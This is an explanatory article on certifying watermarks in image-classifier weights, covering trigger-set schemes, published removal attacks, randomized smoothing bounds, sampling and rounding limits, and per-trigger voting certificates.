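# Certified Watermarks in Model Weights: What a Guarantee Within a Fixed Distance Does and Does Not Protect

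## What does it mean to certify a watermark in a model's weights?

A neural network is a function whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights, often millions of them. Training adjusts the weights until the network can do its job, such as sorting photographs into categories. Training is expensive, but anyone who gets hold of the weights file can cheaply copy the network and run it, alter it or sell it on. The weights can be written as one long list, a vector θ, which is a point in a space with one dimension per weight. The usual measure of distance between two such points is the L2 distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between corresponding weights. If a thief shifts each of a million weights by 0.001, the altered network is at L2 distance 1 from the original.

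A model watermark is a hidden, checkable property that an owner puts into a network to show later that a copy came from it. Some watermarks come with a certificate, a proof that the owner's check will still pass after any change to the weights smaller than a stated distance.

### Trigger sets and the owner's decision rule

In *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017) put the first such mark in the weights themselves. They averaged the filters of one layer, flattened the result into a vector, multiplied it by a secret matrix and read the sign of each entry in the product as one bit. An extra term in the training objective adjusted the weights so that these bits matched the owner's message. Reading the message requires access to the weights, so the owner cannot read it from a stolen copy that the thief runs only as an online service.

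Other schemes put the mark in the network's behaviour. The owner prepares a trigger set of secret inputs with deliberately odd labels, and trains the network to reproduce those labels along with the ordinary ones. Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking*, did this for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. In one version, the owner prints a word across some of the photographs and labels them all "airplane". The trained network classifies an unmarked photograph of a frog as a frog, but classifies one with the word printed on it as an airplane. Zhang and colleagues also tried overlaid noise and images from an unrelated collection, such as handwritten digits. Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, used 100 abstract pictures, each with its own random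 label. The extra training did not noticeably reduce accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, which was 93.8% with the watermark and 93.4% without.

To test a suspect network, the owner feeds it the trigger set and measures how often it gives the odd labels. This rate is the trigger-set accuracy, f(θ). The owner claims the network if f(θ) reaches a threshold t, which must be higher than unrelated networks would score. Adi and colleagues found that an unmarked CIFAR-10 network agreed with 7% of their labels and a marked one with 100%, so there seems to be plenty of room for a threshold between the two. If an unmarked network had an independent one-in-ten chance of matching each of 100 labels, its chance of scoring 30% or more would be at most e⁻⁸, about 1 in 3,000, by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the probability that an average strays far from its expected value.

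In real networks, however, the guesses are not independent. *Neural Network Laundering* (Aiken, Kim and Woo, 2020) measured how clean networks respond to the trigger sets of Zhang and colleagues. The clean score was 5% on CIFAR-10 photographs with overlaid text, but 52% on handwritten digits labelled "airplane". A network trained without digits tends to put similar-looking digits into the same few classes, and one of those may happen to be the class the owner chose. The score also varied widely from one pass over the training data to the next. The paper therefore sets the minimum threshold at the highest score that clean training produces, which an owner has to measure by training clean networks.

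The owner can miss a copy, when a stolen network scores below t, or make a false accusation, when an independent network scores above it. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021), calls protection against the first error "robustness" and protection against the second "integrity". Raising t makes false accusations less likely but missed copies more likely. *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, by Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022), uses a 30% threshold taken from Lukas and colleagues for some of its CIFAR-10 tests. That threshold leaves a wide margin with text triggers, but with the digit triggers Aiken's clean network would have scored above it and been wrongly identified as a copy.

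How the owner can verify the watermark depends on what they can access. Measuring f(θ) on the unmodified suspect network, which can be called plain verification, requires only the network's outputs. Bansal and colleagues certify a different score, the median of f over many copies of the network, each with random noise added to its weights. This smoothed verification requires the weights, so someone, perhaps a court, has to obtain them first.

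### Why researchers wanted proofs

The early schemes all came with claims of robustness. Uchida and colleagues reported that their watermark stayed complete after fine-tuning (further training of a copied network on labelled data) and after pruning that deleted 65% of the parameters. Zhang and colleagues reported that theirs also survived pruning and fine-tuning. Adi and colleagues found that watermarks present from the start of training survived four kinds of fine-tuning by a simulated thief with as much data and training time as the owner.

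Attacks soon undermined these claims. Wang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Attacks on Digital Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks*, showed that Uchida's method shifts the statistical distribution of the weights. They used this shift to detect the watermark, determine its length and overwrite it. Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks*, attacked the trigger-set schemes. They trained the copy further on labels from the stolen network, first with a penalty on the weights to remove the watermark, then without the penalty to recover accuracy. Bansal and colleagues later had difficulty reproducing a complete removal and could not say why, because Shafieinejad and colleagues had not released their code.

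Aiken and colleagues attacked the same schemes with a more targeted method. Their thief does not know the trigger set, so the thief first approximates it by finding, for each class, the smallest overlay that makes the network assign other images to that class. The thief then looks for neurons that respond much more strongly to images with the overlay than to plain ones, sets their incoming weights to zero, and retrains the network on overlaid images with correct labels. With 0.6% of the original training data, about 36 images per class, this took the text watermark on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 1.4%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 90.2% to 87.7%. The reconstructed overlays did not look like the real ones, but the attack only needed them to activate the same neurons.

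Lukas and colleagues then ran a broad set of removal attacks against eleven published schemes on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger image collection. No scheme withstood every attack. No single attack from the literature removed every watermark, but combinations of attacks did. *Neural Dehydration* (2023) later described one attack that erased ten mainstream trigger-type watermarks with little or no training data. In each round, the evidence for robustness came only from attacks that had already been tried, and the watermarks then failed against one that had not. Bansal and colleagues gave this cycle as their reason for seeking a proof.

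### What the certificate states

Let g(θ) be whatever score the owner checks, plain or smoothed, and t the threshold. A certificate of radius ε for the network θ is a proof that

g(θ + δ) ≥ t for every change δ with ‖δ‖₂ < ε.

Here δ is a vector with one entry for each weight in θ, and ‖δ‖₂ is its L2 length. The settings θ + δ that satisfy the condition fill a ball around the original weights, called a norm ball. The largest ε for which the proof holds is the certified radius. Other norms give balls of other shapes. A proof for the smoothed score does not apply to the plain score.

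The definition covers every set of weights inside the ball, regardless of how an attacker produced them. A thief may know the trigger set, own all the training data and use an attack that nobody has invented yet, and the check will still succeed if the altered weights end up inside the ball. The proof does not cover weights outside the ball, even if a clumsy attack produced them. In experiments, a watermark that survives fine-tuning may have survived a change well beyond any certified radius, but the result applies only to the path that this particular fine-tuning took.

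A stricter threshold t shrinks the certified radius, since fewer altered networks score above it. The owner can always enlarge the radius by lowering t, but this leads to more false accusations. A check that accused everybody would have an unlimited radius. Lukas and colleagues make the same point about robustness in general, which is trivial to achieve unless integrity is also required.

The definition does not cover independently trained networks, so a certificate cannot show that a high score means theft. The proof by Bansal and colleagues concerns only whether the score survives changes to the weights. They assume that an unrelated network would match the trigger labels less often than chance, and they note that this assumption fails if the labels are sensible, because any competent network would then score well.

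A certificate also does not stop someone else from claiming the same network. A thief can train a second trigger set into the copy, which Adi and colleagues call ownership piracy. If the change to the weights is small enough, the certificate guarantees that the owner's mark survives, but the copy now carries both marks and a judge has to decide which came first. Adi and colleagues address this with cryptographic commitments, in which the owner publishes a sealed version of the trigger set on a recorded date and opens it only in a dispute.

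Dates help much less against a dishonest accuser who plans ahead than against a thief who arrives late. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had the accuser search for adversarial examples, inputs altered so that networks misclassify them, that fool many independently trained networks in the same way. The accuser can then submit these as a trigger set and use them as evidence against networks that nobody stole. The attack succeeded on every scheme that fitted their general description, and against Rekognition, Amazon's commercial image-recognition service. *FIT-Print* (2025) reports the same weakness in model fingerprinting, where the owner plants nothing and tests for behaviour that the network already has. A wider ball does not protect the people such an accuser targets, because their networks were never copies.

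### Computing the distance exactly

The most direct way to get a certificate is to find the smallest change to the weights that removes the watermark, because every smaller change must then fail. *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification* (Goldberger, Adi and colleagues, 2020) does this with a network verifier, a program that normally takes a fixed network and either finds an input that produces some unwanted output or proves that none exists. The paper instead fixes the trigger input and treats the changes to the weights as the unknowns. The verifier then determines whether any change within a given distance flips the trigger's label, and a binary search over distances approximates the smallest such change.

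Their toy network has two hidden units and two outputs. On the input (3, 4), the hidden units take the values 0 and 2, and the output weights turn these into scores of −2 for label 1 and 2 for label 2. The network therefore picks label 2 by a margin of 4. Only the two output weights from the second hidden unit affect the scores, because the first unit is at zero. Raising the weight for label 1 by 1 and lowering the weight for label 2 by 1 moves each score by 2 and produces a tie. This is the smallest change to these weights that does so, measured by its largest single entry (the L∞ norm). Its L2 norm is √2.

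Goldberger and colleagues applied the method to a network with 150 hidden neurons, trained on the MNIST collection of handwritten digits and watermarked with 100 trigger images made by the recipe of Adi and colleagues. They allowed changes only to the output layer and measured them in L∞ or in L1, the sum of the absolute changes. Removing one trigger required an L∞ change of between 0.30 and 0.38 and cut the network's accuracy from 97% to about 87%. Removing all 100 required a change of 2.18 and left accuracy at 5%, so they concluded that 100 triggers were enough for this network.

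That conclusion overstates how well the watermark is protected. A thief only needs to remove enough triggers to fall below the owner's threshold. In one of the paper's L1 experiments, a change designed to remove five triggers removed 80 of the 100 with no significant loss of accuracy. That leaves a score of 20%, so an owner using a 30% threshold would miss the copy. The distances are also exact only if the thief leaves the hidden layer unchanged. The output layer holds 1,500 of this network's roughly 119,000 weights, and being able to change the rest can only reduce the size of the smallest change needed for removal.

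The exact method becomes much harder to use without that restriction. Each hidden neuron in such a network either passes its value on or outputs zero, so a solver may have to consider both cases for every neuron, and the number of combinations doubles with each one added. This problem is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in the worst case. If the thief may change the hidden layer, the solver also needs a separate copy of the network for each trigger image, so 100 images and 150 neurons produce 15,000 of these two-way choices. If several layers may change at once, the unknowns multiply one another and the problem is no longer a standard verification query. Output-layer changes measured in L∞ avoid these difficulties because they reduce to a linear program, which solvers handle well. Even switching from L∞ to L1 limited Goldberger and colleagues to five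 triggers at a time.

Refaeli and Katz (2021), in *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks*, considered changes to several layers as a way to repair faulty networks. For watermarks, Bansal and colleagues used a provable lower bound on the distance instead of the exact distance. They get this bound by adding random noise to the weights, a method that needs little enough computation to run on ResNet-18, an image classifier with about eleven million weights.

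## How does adding noise to the weights produce a guarantee?

An owner cannot test every possible change within a fixed distance of the original weights, and trigger-set accuracy may drop sharply between two nearby settings. Adding random noise avoids both problems. Suppose the owner makes thousands of noisy copies of the original network, and a court later makes thousands of noisy copies of a slightly altered one. The distributions of the two groups overlap heavily, so the scores in the first group limit how low the typical score in the second can be. Bansal and colleagues took this technique, called randomized smoothing, from research on adversarial examples, where the attacker alters an image instead of a network.

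### Smoothing a classifier's inputs

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, made image classifiers more stable by voting. They add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel of an image x, classify many noisy versions, and return the class that comes up most often. Take the case of two classes, and let p be the probability that a noisy version of x lands in the winning class. The vote then goes the same way for every altered image x + δ with

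‖δ‖₂ < σ Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If 84% of the noisy versions fall in the winning class, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1, so the radius is about σ. If 97.7% do, the radius is about 2σ. If only slightly more than half do, the radius is close to 0.

The formula uses only p and σ, not the number of layers or the training method, so the technique works on networks far too large for the exact verifier of Goldberger and colleagues. Cohen and colleagues certified a 50-layer network on ImageNet. They also proved that p and σ alone can't certify a larger radius, because for any δ longer than the radius, some classifier has the same p at x but a different vote at x + δ.

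### Percentiles instead of votes

A vote works for class labels, but trigger-set accuracy is a number between 0 and 100%. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses the same problem for object detectors, which output the coordinates of boxes around the objects in a picture. It replaces the vote with the median and other percentiles of the outputs over the noisy versions. It doesn't use the mean because a few extreme outputs can move a mean a long way, so a guarantee about the mean has to allow for the full range of outputs the function could produce.

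For a function f with numerical outputs and Gaussian noise G, let h_p(x) be the value below which f(x + G) falls with probability p. The median is h₅₀%(x). If the outputs come in steps, like a score out of 100 triggers, more than one value can fit this description, so the formal definition has an upper and a lower version.

The choice between a mean and a percentile matters for watermarks too. Suppose almost all noisy copies of a network score close to 90%. With σ = 1, a bound based on the mean can guarantee at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) − 1), or 61%, after a change of length 1. It is this low because the same mean could come from a network whose noisy copies score 100% nine times out of ten and zero otherwise, and the bound has to hold for that network as well. The percentile bound stays near 90% because it takes into account how closely the scores cluster.

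### From images to weights

Trigger-set accuracy depends on both the trigger images and the weights. In work on adversarial examples, the attacker changes the images while the weights stay fixed. Bansal and colleagues instead consider a thief who changes the weights while the trigger images stay fixed, so they add the noise to the weights. The same mathematics applies because it doesn't depend on what the coordinates represent. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) had already stated the guarantee for any yes-or-no function on any space, without requiring Gaussian noise.

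The resulting bound is

h₅₀%(θ + δ) ≥ h_q(θ) for every δ with ‖δ‖₂ < ε, where q = Φ(−ε/σ).

The left side is the median score over noisy copies of the altered network, which smoothed verification measures. The right side is a lower percentile of the scores over noisy copies of the original network, which the owner can estimate before any theft.

With σ = 1 and ε = 1, q is Φ(−1) = 0.159, so the owner looks at about the 16th percentile. On CIFAR-10 with text triggers, Bansal and colleagues found a score of 51% at that percentile. A thief who moves that network's weights by less than 1, in any direction, cannot bring its median score below 51%. The owner therefore has a certificate of radius 1 if the threshold is 30%, but not if it is 60%.

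### The worst case is a half-space

To see why the bound holds, keep σ = 1 and ε = 1, and let a be the original network's 16th-percentile score. Call a weight setting bad if it scores below a. At most 16% of the noisy copies around θ are bad. The altered network's median falls below a only if at least half of the noisy copies around θ + δ are bad. The proof therefore has to show that a set of weight settings containing 16% of the noisy copies around θ cannot contain half of those around θ + δ.

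Nobody knows the shape of the bad region in a real network, so the proof assumes the most harmful shape possible. At any point z, the density of the second cloud divided by that of the first is exp(δ·z/σ² + constant). This ratio depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ, and it increases with that distance. Of all the regions that contain 16% of the first cloud, the one that contains the most of the second is therefore made up of the points farthest along δ. These points form a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved the general rule in 1933 for statistical tests, where the fixed share is the rate of false alarms and the best test raises the alarm wherever the ratio of the two densities is highest.

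Only the direction of δ matters, so we can work in one dimension, with the original weight at 0. The worst bad region is everything above 1, which contains 15.9% of the noise. If the thief moves the weight to 0.5, that share rises to 30.9%. At 1 it reaches exactly 50%, and the guarantee ends. Other regions that start with 15.9% of the noise do less harm. After a move to 1, two tails, below −1.41 and above 1.41, contain only 35% of the noise, and a narrow band from −0.2 to 0.2 contains 10%.

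The same reasoning works for any σ and ε. A half-space that contains a share Φ(−ε/σ) of the first cloud begins at distance ε from θ. If the weights move a distance r straight towards it, the boundary is then ε − r away, and the half-space contains a share Φ(−(ε − r)/σ) of the second cloud, which is less than half for every r below ε.

A real network's bad region is unlikely to be a half-space directly in the thief's path, so the true safe distance may be much longer than the certified one. Cohen and colleagues show how large this gap can get using a classifier on a line that answers B in a band around 0 and A everywhere else. If the band runs from −0.61 to 0.61 and σ = 1, A gets 54% of the votes at 0 and the certified radius is 0.1. Yet A wins the vote at every point on the line, since less of the noise falls inside the band as you move away from 0. Chiang and colleagues found possible evidence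 of a similar gap in practice. When they attacked their smoothed detector within the certified distance, it found only 1.1% fewer objects. However, they used just five noise samples to choose the direction of each step, so a more careful attack might have done more damage.

The bound does not depend on the number of weights, although the noise vector gets longer as that number grows. With σ = 1 and eleven million weights, its typical length is √11,000,000, or about 3,300. The certificate at ε = 1 therefore uses noise thousands of times longer than the largest change it covers. Cohen and colleagues describe such large noise as drowning out the small adversarial change.

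### Reading the bound off 10,000 noisy copies

No formula gives the percentiles of a real network's scores, so Bansal and colleagues estimate them by sampling. They make 10,000 copies of the weights, add fresh noise to each, measure every copy's trigger-set accuracy and sort the results from lowest to highest. The 5,000th result is the estimated median. For a certificate at ε = 1, the natural choice would be about the 1,587th result, which is 15.9% of the way up.

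By chance, however, that entry could lie above the true percentile, and the certificate would then overstate the guarantee. The algorithm therefore uses a lower entry. The number of copies that score below the true 15.9th percentile varies between runs like the number of heads from a biased coin, with a mean of 1,587 and a standard deviation of about 37. The algorithm finds the highest position k such that, with confidence c, more than k copies fall below the true percentile, which means that the kth entry does too. If c is 99.9%, the level that Cohen and colleagues used, k is about 1,475. At the 99.999% that Chiang and colleagues used, it is about 1,430.

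This margin costs little at short distances and a lot at long ones, as these values for σ = 1 show.

| Distance ε | Percentile Φ(−ε/σ) | Entry out of 10,000 | Entry at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 42% | 4,207 | about 4,055 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 3,085 | about 2,940 |
| 1 | 16% | 1,587 | about 1,475 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 228 | about 180 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 13 | 3 |
| 3.5 | 0.02% | 2 | none |

In the last row, so few copies fall below the percentile that even the lowest score in the sample is not a safe bound, and the algorithm returns "null". This limits the radius however good the watermark is. Even if all n noisy copies score 100%, the owner can conclude only that bad copies are rare, and the largest certifiable radius is σ Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)), where α is the accepted chance of error. Cohen and colleagues derived this formula for images. With α = 0.001, it gives about 3.2σ for 10,000 copies and 3.8σ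 for 100,000, while 5σ would take about 24 million. Because the limit grows so slowly with the number of copies, an owner who wants a much larger radius has to use stronger noise. The radii that Bansal and colleagues obtained were well below 3.2σ, so the scores of the noisy copies limited them, not the number of copies.

Sampling also means that the bound holds only with a stated confidence. At 99.9% confidence, up to one certification run in a thousand may give a bound that is too high. That confidence level no longer applies if an owner reruns the procedure with fresh noise and keeps the best result, so a court should ask how many runs there were.

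The court's test is also subject to sampling error, because the bound applies to the exact median score of the altered network and the court can only estimate that median. The published procedure takes the middle score in the sample and allows no margin for error. Suppose the owner's threshold equals the certified score at ε = 1, and a thief moves the weights by 0.9 in the worst possible direction. Then 46% of noisy copies score below the threshold. With 10,000 copies, the court will almost never find half of them below it. With 100 copies, that will happen about one time in four, and the court will miss the watermark even though the certificate holds. Cohen and colleagues warn of a similar weakness for images, where an attacker near the edge of the radius can often force their voting procedure to abstain.

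### Training a network to tolerate the noise

The bound holds for any network, however it was trained. For a network with an ordinary trigger-set watermark, though, it would probably be useless, because the noisy copies would no longer give the trigger inputs their odd labels and the 16th-percentile score would be close to zero. Cohen and colleagues had the same problem with images. In high dimensions, Gaussian noise puts almost nothing near its centre, so a classifier trained only on clean photographs has had no training on anything like the noisy ones it has to classify. They therefore trained on noisy photographs, and Bansal and colleagues train with noisy weights for the same reason.

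The algorithm alternates between two kinds of step. In an ordinary step, which adds no noise, it takes a batch of training images, computes the gradient (the direction of weight change that increases the error fastest) and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction.

In a trigger step, the algorithm takes a batch of trigger images with the owner's labels and uses 20 noise levels, from σ = 0.05 to σ = 1. At each level, it draws 100 noise vectors, adds each one to the current weights and computes the gradient at the noisy setting. It then updates the clean weights using the average of all 2,000 gradients, because a single noise vector would give a very erratic direction, while the average is closer to the direction that improves the noisy copies overall.

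The method includes weaker noise levels because full-strength noise on every weight made training unstable. Bansal and colleagues describe the noise as rising in increments, but their pseudocode updates the weights only after averaging over all 20 levels, so the order of the levels makes no difference and the benefit must come from mixing weak noise with strong. The method also reduced accuracy on ordinary images. To recover some of that accuracy, they trained without the watermark for the first five of 100 passes through the data, then added the trigger steps. The full procedure roughly doubled the computing time.

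The trigger steps in training reduce the average error of the noisy copies, but the certificate depends on how well the copies near the bottom of the ranking score. A network could therefore have a good average and a poor 16th percentile. This mismatch cannot make a certificate false, because the owner measures the percentile separately after training, but a training method aimed at the low percentiles might give larger radii from the same network.

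### A smoothed score is not a plain score

Cohen and colleagues run the noisy vote each time someone submits an image, so their guarantee protects the classifier people use. A thief has no reason to add noise, so the thief's customers get predictions from the plain weights, and only someone checking for the watermark adds noise. This adds no delay for users, but the certificate covers a quantity that the thief's customers never see.

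A bound on the smoothed score, which is a median over noisy copies of the weights, does not bound the plain score of the weights themselves, because the two scores can differ completely. In the example of a single weight at 0, suppose that every setting scores 100% except those in a tiny interval around 0.5, which score zero. A thief who moves the weight to 0.5 brings the plain score down to zero, but the smoothed score is still 100% because almost all the noisy copies land outside the interval. If instead only the settings in that interval score 100% and all others score zero, the plain score at 0.5 is 100% and the smoothed score is zero.

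Bansal and colleagues found that a certified watermark in a real network can be strong by the smoothed score and absent by the plain score, or the reverse. After 50 passes of fine-tuning at a low learning rate, a watermarked CIFAR-10 network had a plain score of 9.4% and a smoothed score of 100%. An owner who could see only the network's outputs would have found no more than chance agreement. In another attack, they replaced the network's last layer with random weights and retrained only that layer. The smoothed score fell below 30% within 32 seconds and eventually reached zero, while the plain score was still 100% after an hour. Presumably the new layer could not tolerate noise because it had been trained without any. Both attacks appear to have moved the weights outside the certified ball, so neither contradicts the proof.

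The certificate is therefore no use to an owner who can reach the copy only through an online service. The owner might get the weights through a court order, but would first need enough evidence to obtain one, and that evidence would probably have to come from plain verification. Even if the owner gets the weights, the guarantee applies only if they are still numerically close to the original weights. A thief can move them far away by rescaling them, without changing what the network computes.

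The threshold also needs to be reconsidered, because clean networks' plain scores are a poor guide to how their noisy copies would score. In the text-trigger scheme every trigger image has the same label, so a noisy copy that labelled every image "airplane" would score 100%. Training does not prevent this, because the ordinary steps use no noise and the noisy copies never have to classify an ordinary photograph. The noisy copies of an unrelated network might each output mostly one arbitrary class, which would keep their median score low, but an owner would have to measure this. Bansal and colleagues report no smoothed scores for unmarked networks, so their results do not show what threshold would keep false accusations rare under smoothed verification.

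### Rounding errors

The proof treats weights and noise as exact real numbers, but a computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds the result of every addition. These errors are around 10⁻⁸ in the common 32-bit format and 10⁻⁴ in the 16-bit format, but their effect on a certificate may not be equally small.

Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics*, showed that this assumption is wrong. Their counterexample is a few lines of code that subtract a = 210/255 from a number x, add a back, and return 1 if the result equals x and 0 otherwise. In exact arithmetic the code always returns 1, but on a computer, rounding sometimes changes the last digits. It returns 1 practically every time when x is a plus noise, but only 46% of the time when x is 0 plus noise.

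With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, the smoothed answer at a is therefore 1, and the standard procedure certifies that answer within a radius of 1.26. But the point 0 is 0.82 away and the smoothed answer there is 0, so the certificate is false. More samples would not correct it, and a tighter statistical bound makes the error worse by raising the certified radius to 1.9.

In exact arithmetic, the two clouds overlap, so noise around a and noise around 0 can produce the same numbers, only with different probabilities. This overlap fails on a computer because rounding leaves traces in the last digits that partly reveal which point the noise was added to. These traces are weak in a single coordinate, but thousands of coordinates together identify the point almost completely. Voráček and Hein estimate that for two nearly identical CIFAR-10 images, the chance that a noisy version of one could also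 be a noisy version of the other may be as low as 2 in 10 million. They used this rounding effect to build a classifier with a certified radius of 3 at each of 1,000 test images, although every image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1.

Voráček and Hein built these classifiers deliberately to produce false certificates. On ordinary image classifiers, their corrected procedure gave nearly the same radii as the standard one. A watermark certificate would probably go wrong only if the trigger-set accuracy depended on the last digits of the weights, and an honest owner has no reason to design such a network. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reported that rounding errors can also break certificates for models that nobody had rigged, including smoothed ones. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce the result for smoothing. They suspect that the attack counted some chance sampling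 errors as real failures, because it tried many candidate changes and did not require a clear margin in the vote. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* lists as a limitation that it did not study how the attack's success rate relates to the error that random sampling already allows.

The correction works well for images because pixel values lie on a grid of 256 levels. Voráček and Hein round the noisy image to the same grid and draw the rounded values directly, from probabilities computed in exact arithmetic. This lowers the certified radius in their counterexample to 0.6, which is short of the point 0.82 away. The extra computing time is negligible for image classifiers.

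Weights do not start out on such a grid. For real-valued inputs, Voráček and Hein suggest rounding the point to a grid before certifying it, then subtracting the rounding distance from the radius. With a spacing of 1/1000, no value moves by more than 1/2000, so the radius of a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, shrinks by at most about 0.028. For a network with eleven million weights, the same spacing could shrink the radius by up to 1.66, which is more than the radii under discussion. Even if an owner released weights that already lay on the grid, a thief's altered weights might not, so the court would still have to round them. A finer grid reduces the loss but requires computing many more exact probabilities.

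## How large a change have classifier watermarks been certified against?

For image classifiers with about eleven million weights, the published certificates reach an L2 distance of roughly 1. The exact figure depends on the images, the noise level, the owner's threshold and how the owner combines the results from the noisy copies. On CIFAR-10, counting votes on each trigger separately, instead of taking a median over whole networks, raised the distance at which every trigger still matches from about 0.75 to 1.25.

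### Certified scores at each distance

Bansal and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with a noise level of σ = 1. They used half of each training set and kept the other half for simulated attacks. They used the text, noise and unrelated-image triggers of Zhang and colleagues. The unrelated images were digits for the CIFAR-10 network and CIFAR-10 photographs for the MNIST network. This table gives the lowest smoothed score that each network can have after a change of the stated length to its weights.

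| Distance | CIFAR-10, text | CIFAR-10, noise | CIFAR-10, unrelated images | MNIST, text | MNIST, noise | MNIST, unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% | 91% | 94% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 47% | 7% | 45% |
| 0.8 | 93% | 100% | 97% | 3% | 0% | 4% |
| 1.0 | 51% | 47% | 35% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.2 | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

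An owner with a 30% threshold can therefore claim a radius of 1.0 on CIFAR-10 with any of the three trigger types. On MNIST, the radius is 0.6 with text or unrelated images and 0.4 with noise. Bansal and colleagues don't explain the smaller radii on MNIST, which is a much easier dataset to classify.

Once the certified scores start to fall, they fall steeply. With text triggers on CIFAR-10, the certified score for a change of 0.8 comes from about the 21st percentile of the noisy copies' scores, and the one for 1.2 from about the 12th. So roughly four in five noisy copies score 93% or better, about one in ten scores 5% or worse, and few land in between. All the triggers in a scheme share one label, which may be why a noisy copy tends to get nearly all of them right or nearly all wrong.

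Because of this pattern, raising the threshold from 30% to 90% only reduces the CIFAR-10 radius from 1.0 to 0.8. An owner who uses digit triggers probably needs a stricter threshold anyway, because a clean network tested by Aiken and colleagues scored 52% on such digits under plain verification, well above the 35% that the certificate guarantees at distance 1.

### What a larger radius costs

Besides doubling the training time, the watermark reduced accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images from 89.3% to 86.0%, so the network made about 30% more mistakes. Accuracy fell by only 0.1 points on MNIST (99.5% to 99.4%) and 1.1 points on CIFAR-100, a similar photograph dataset with 100 classes (68.3% to 67.2%). Bansal and colleagues conclude that the loss does not grow with the difficulty of the task. But they give no certified radii for CIFAR-100, and one of their fine-tuning runs completely erased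 the watermark there, so the loss may have been smaller because the watermark was weaker.

An owner who wants a larger radius can train and verify with stronger noise. Bansal and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with text triggers.

| Noise level σ | Ordinary accuracy | Score at 0.8 | Score at 1.0 | Score at 1.2 | Score at 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 86.0% | 93% | 51% | 5% | 0% |
| 1.1 | 84.6% | 97% | 63% | 13% | 0% |
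| 1.2 | 84.2% | 100% | 98% | 74% | 24% |

At the 30% threshold, raising σ from 1.0 to 1.2 extends the radius from 1.0 to 1.2 and costs another 1.8 points of accuracy.

The gain is uneven, though. The percentile behind each score depends only on the ratio ε/σ, so if networks tolerated stronger noise equally well, the 51% at distance 1.0 would also be the score at 1.1 for σ = 1.1 and at 1.2 for σ = 1.2. The network trained at σ = 1.2 scores clearly higher, at 74%, while the one at σ = 1.1 shows no such jump. Bansal and colleagues report one figure for each noise level and no spread between training runs, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

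They could not train a network at σ = 1.5 with the same settings. They mention other settings that worked and gave a more robust watermark, but leave out the results because the networks would not be comparable.

### Voting on each trigger separately

*IPCert* (Jiang, Fang and Gong, 2023) also adds Gaussian noise to the weights, but it combines the noisy copies' results separately for each trigger instead of taking the median score of whole copies. All the noisy copies classify the trigger, and their most common label is compared with the owner's label. The score, called the matching rate, is the share of triggers for which the two labels agree.

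Each trigger then has a certified radius of its own, from the result that Cohen and colleagues proved for images. Let p_A be the share of noisy copies that give the winning label A, and p_B the share that give the runner-up B. The verdict stays the same for every change to the weights shorter than

r = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The formula comes from applying the half-space argument to two labels at once. In the worst case, moving the weights by r lowers A's share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ) and raises B's share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). The vote is tied when these shares are equal, and solving for r gives the formula.

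Suppose σ = 1, 84% of the noisy copies give a trigger the owner's label, and the other 16% all give the same wrong label. The radius is then (1 + 1)/2 = 1. If the wrong answers are scattered and the most common one gets only 2.3%, the radius rises to (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5, because a thief would have to move the weights further to make any wrong label as common as the owner's.

The certified matching rate at distance R is the share of triggers for which the verdict on the original network is the owner's label and the radius is larger than R. If five triggers all have the right verdict and their radii are 0.4, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.3, the rate is 60% at R = 1 and 40% at R = 1.2.

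Jiang and colleagues estimate the vote shares from 10,000 noisy copies. To allow for sampling error, they put a lower confidence bound on p_A and an upper one on p_B. Even a unanimous vote then gives a radius of at most about 3.1σ, almost the same ceiling as for the median method. They allow a 0.1% chance of error for each trigger but do not divide this allowance among the 100 triggers. The chances of error could therefore add up to 10%, so the certified rate as a whole is guaranteed to hold with only 90% confidence. Dividing the allowance would shorten the radius by less than 0.02 for a trigger that 90% of the copies get right.

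### Why votes can beat a median

Suppose there are three noisy copies and three triggers, and each copy gets a different trigger wrong. Every copy scores 67%, so the median is 67%. But two of the three copies get each trigger right, so the matching rate by voting is 100%. Voting gives a higher rate because the other copies can outvote one copy's mistake on a trigger, whereas the median is the score of the middle copy.

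Voting on each trigger separately can guarantee a higher score than the median method at the same distance. If half of the triggers fail in one tenth of the noisy copies and the other half fail in a different tenth, 80% of the copies score 100% and 20% score 50%. At σ = 1 and distance 1, the median method uses the 16th percentile and can guarantee only 50%. But each trigger has the right label in 90% of the copies, which gives it a radius of at least 1.28, so voting guarantees 100% at distance 1.

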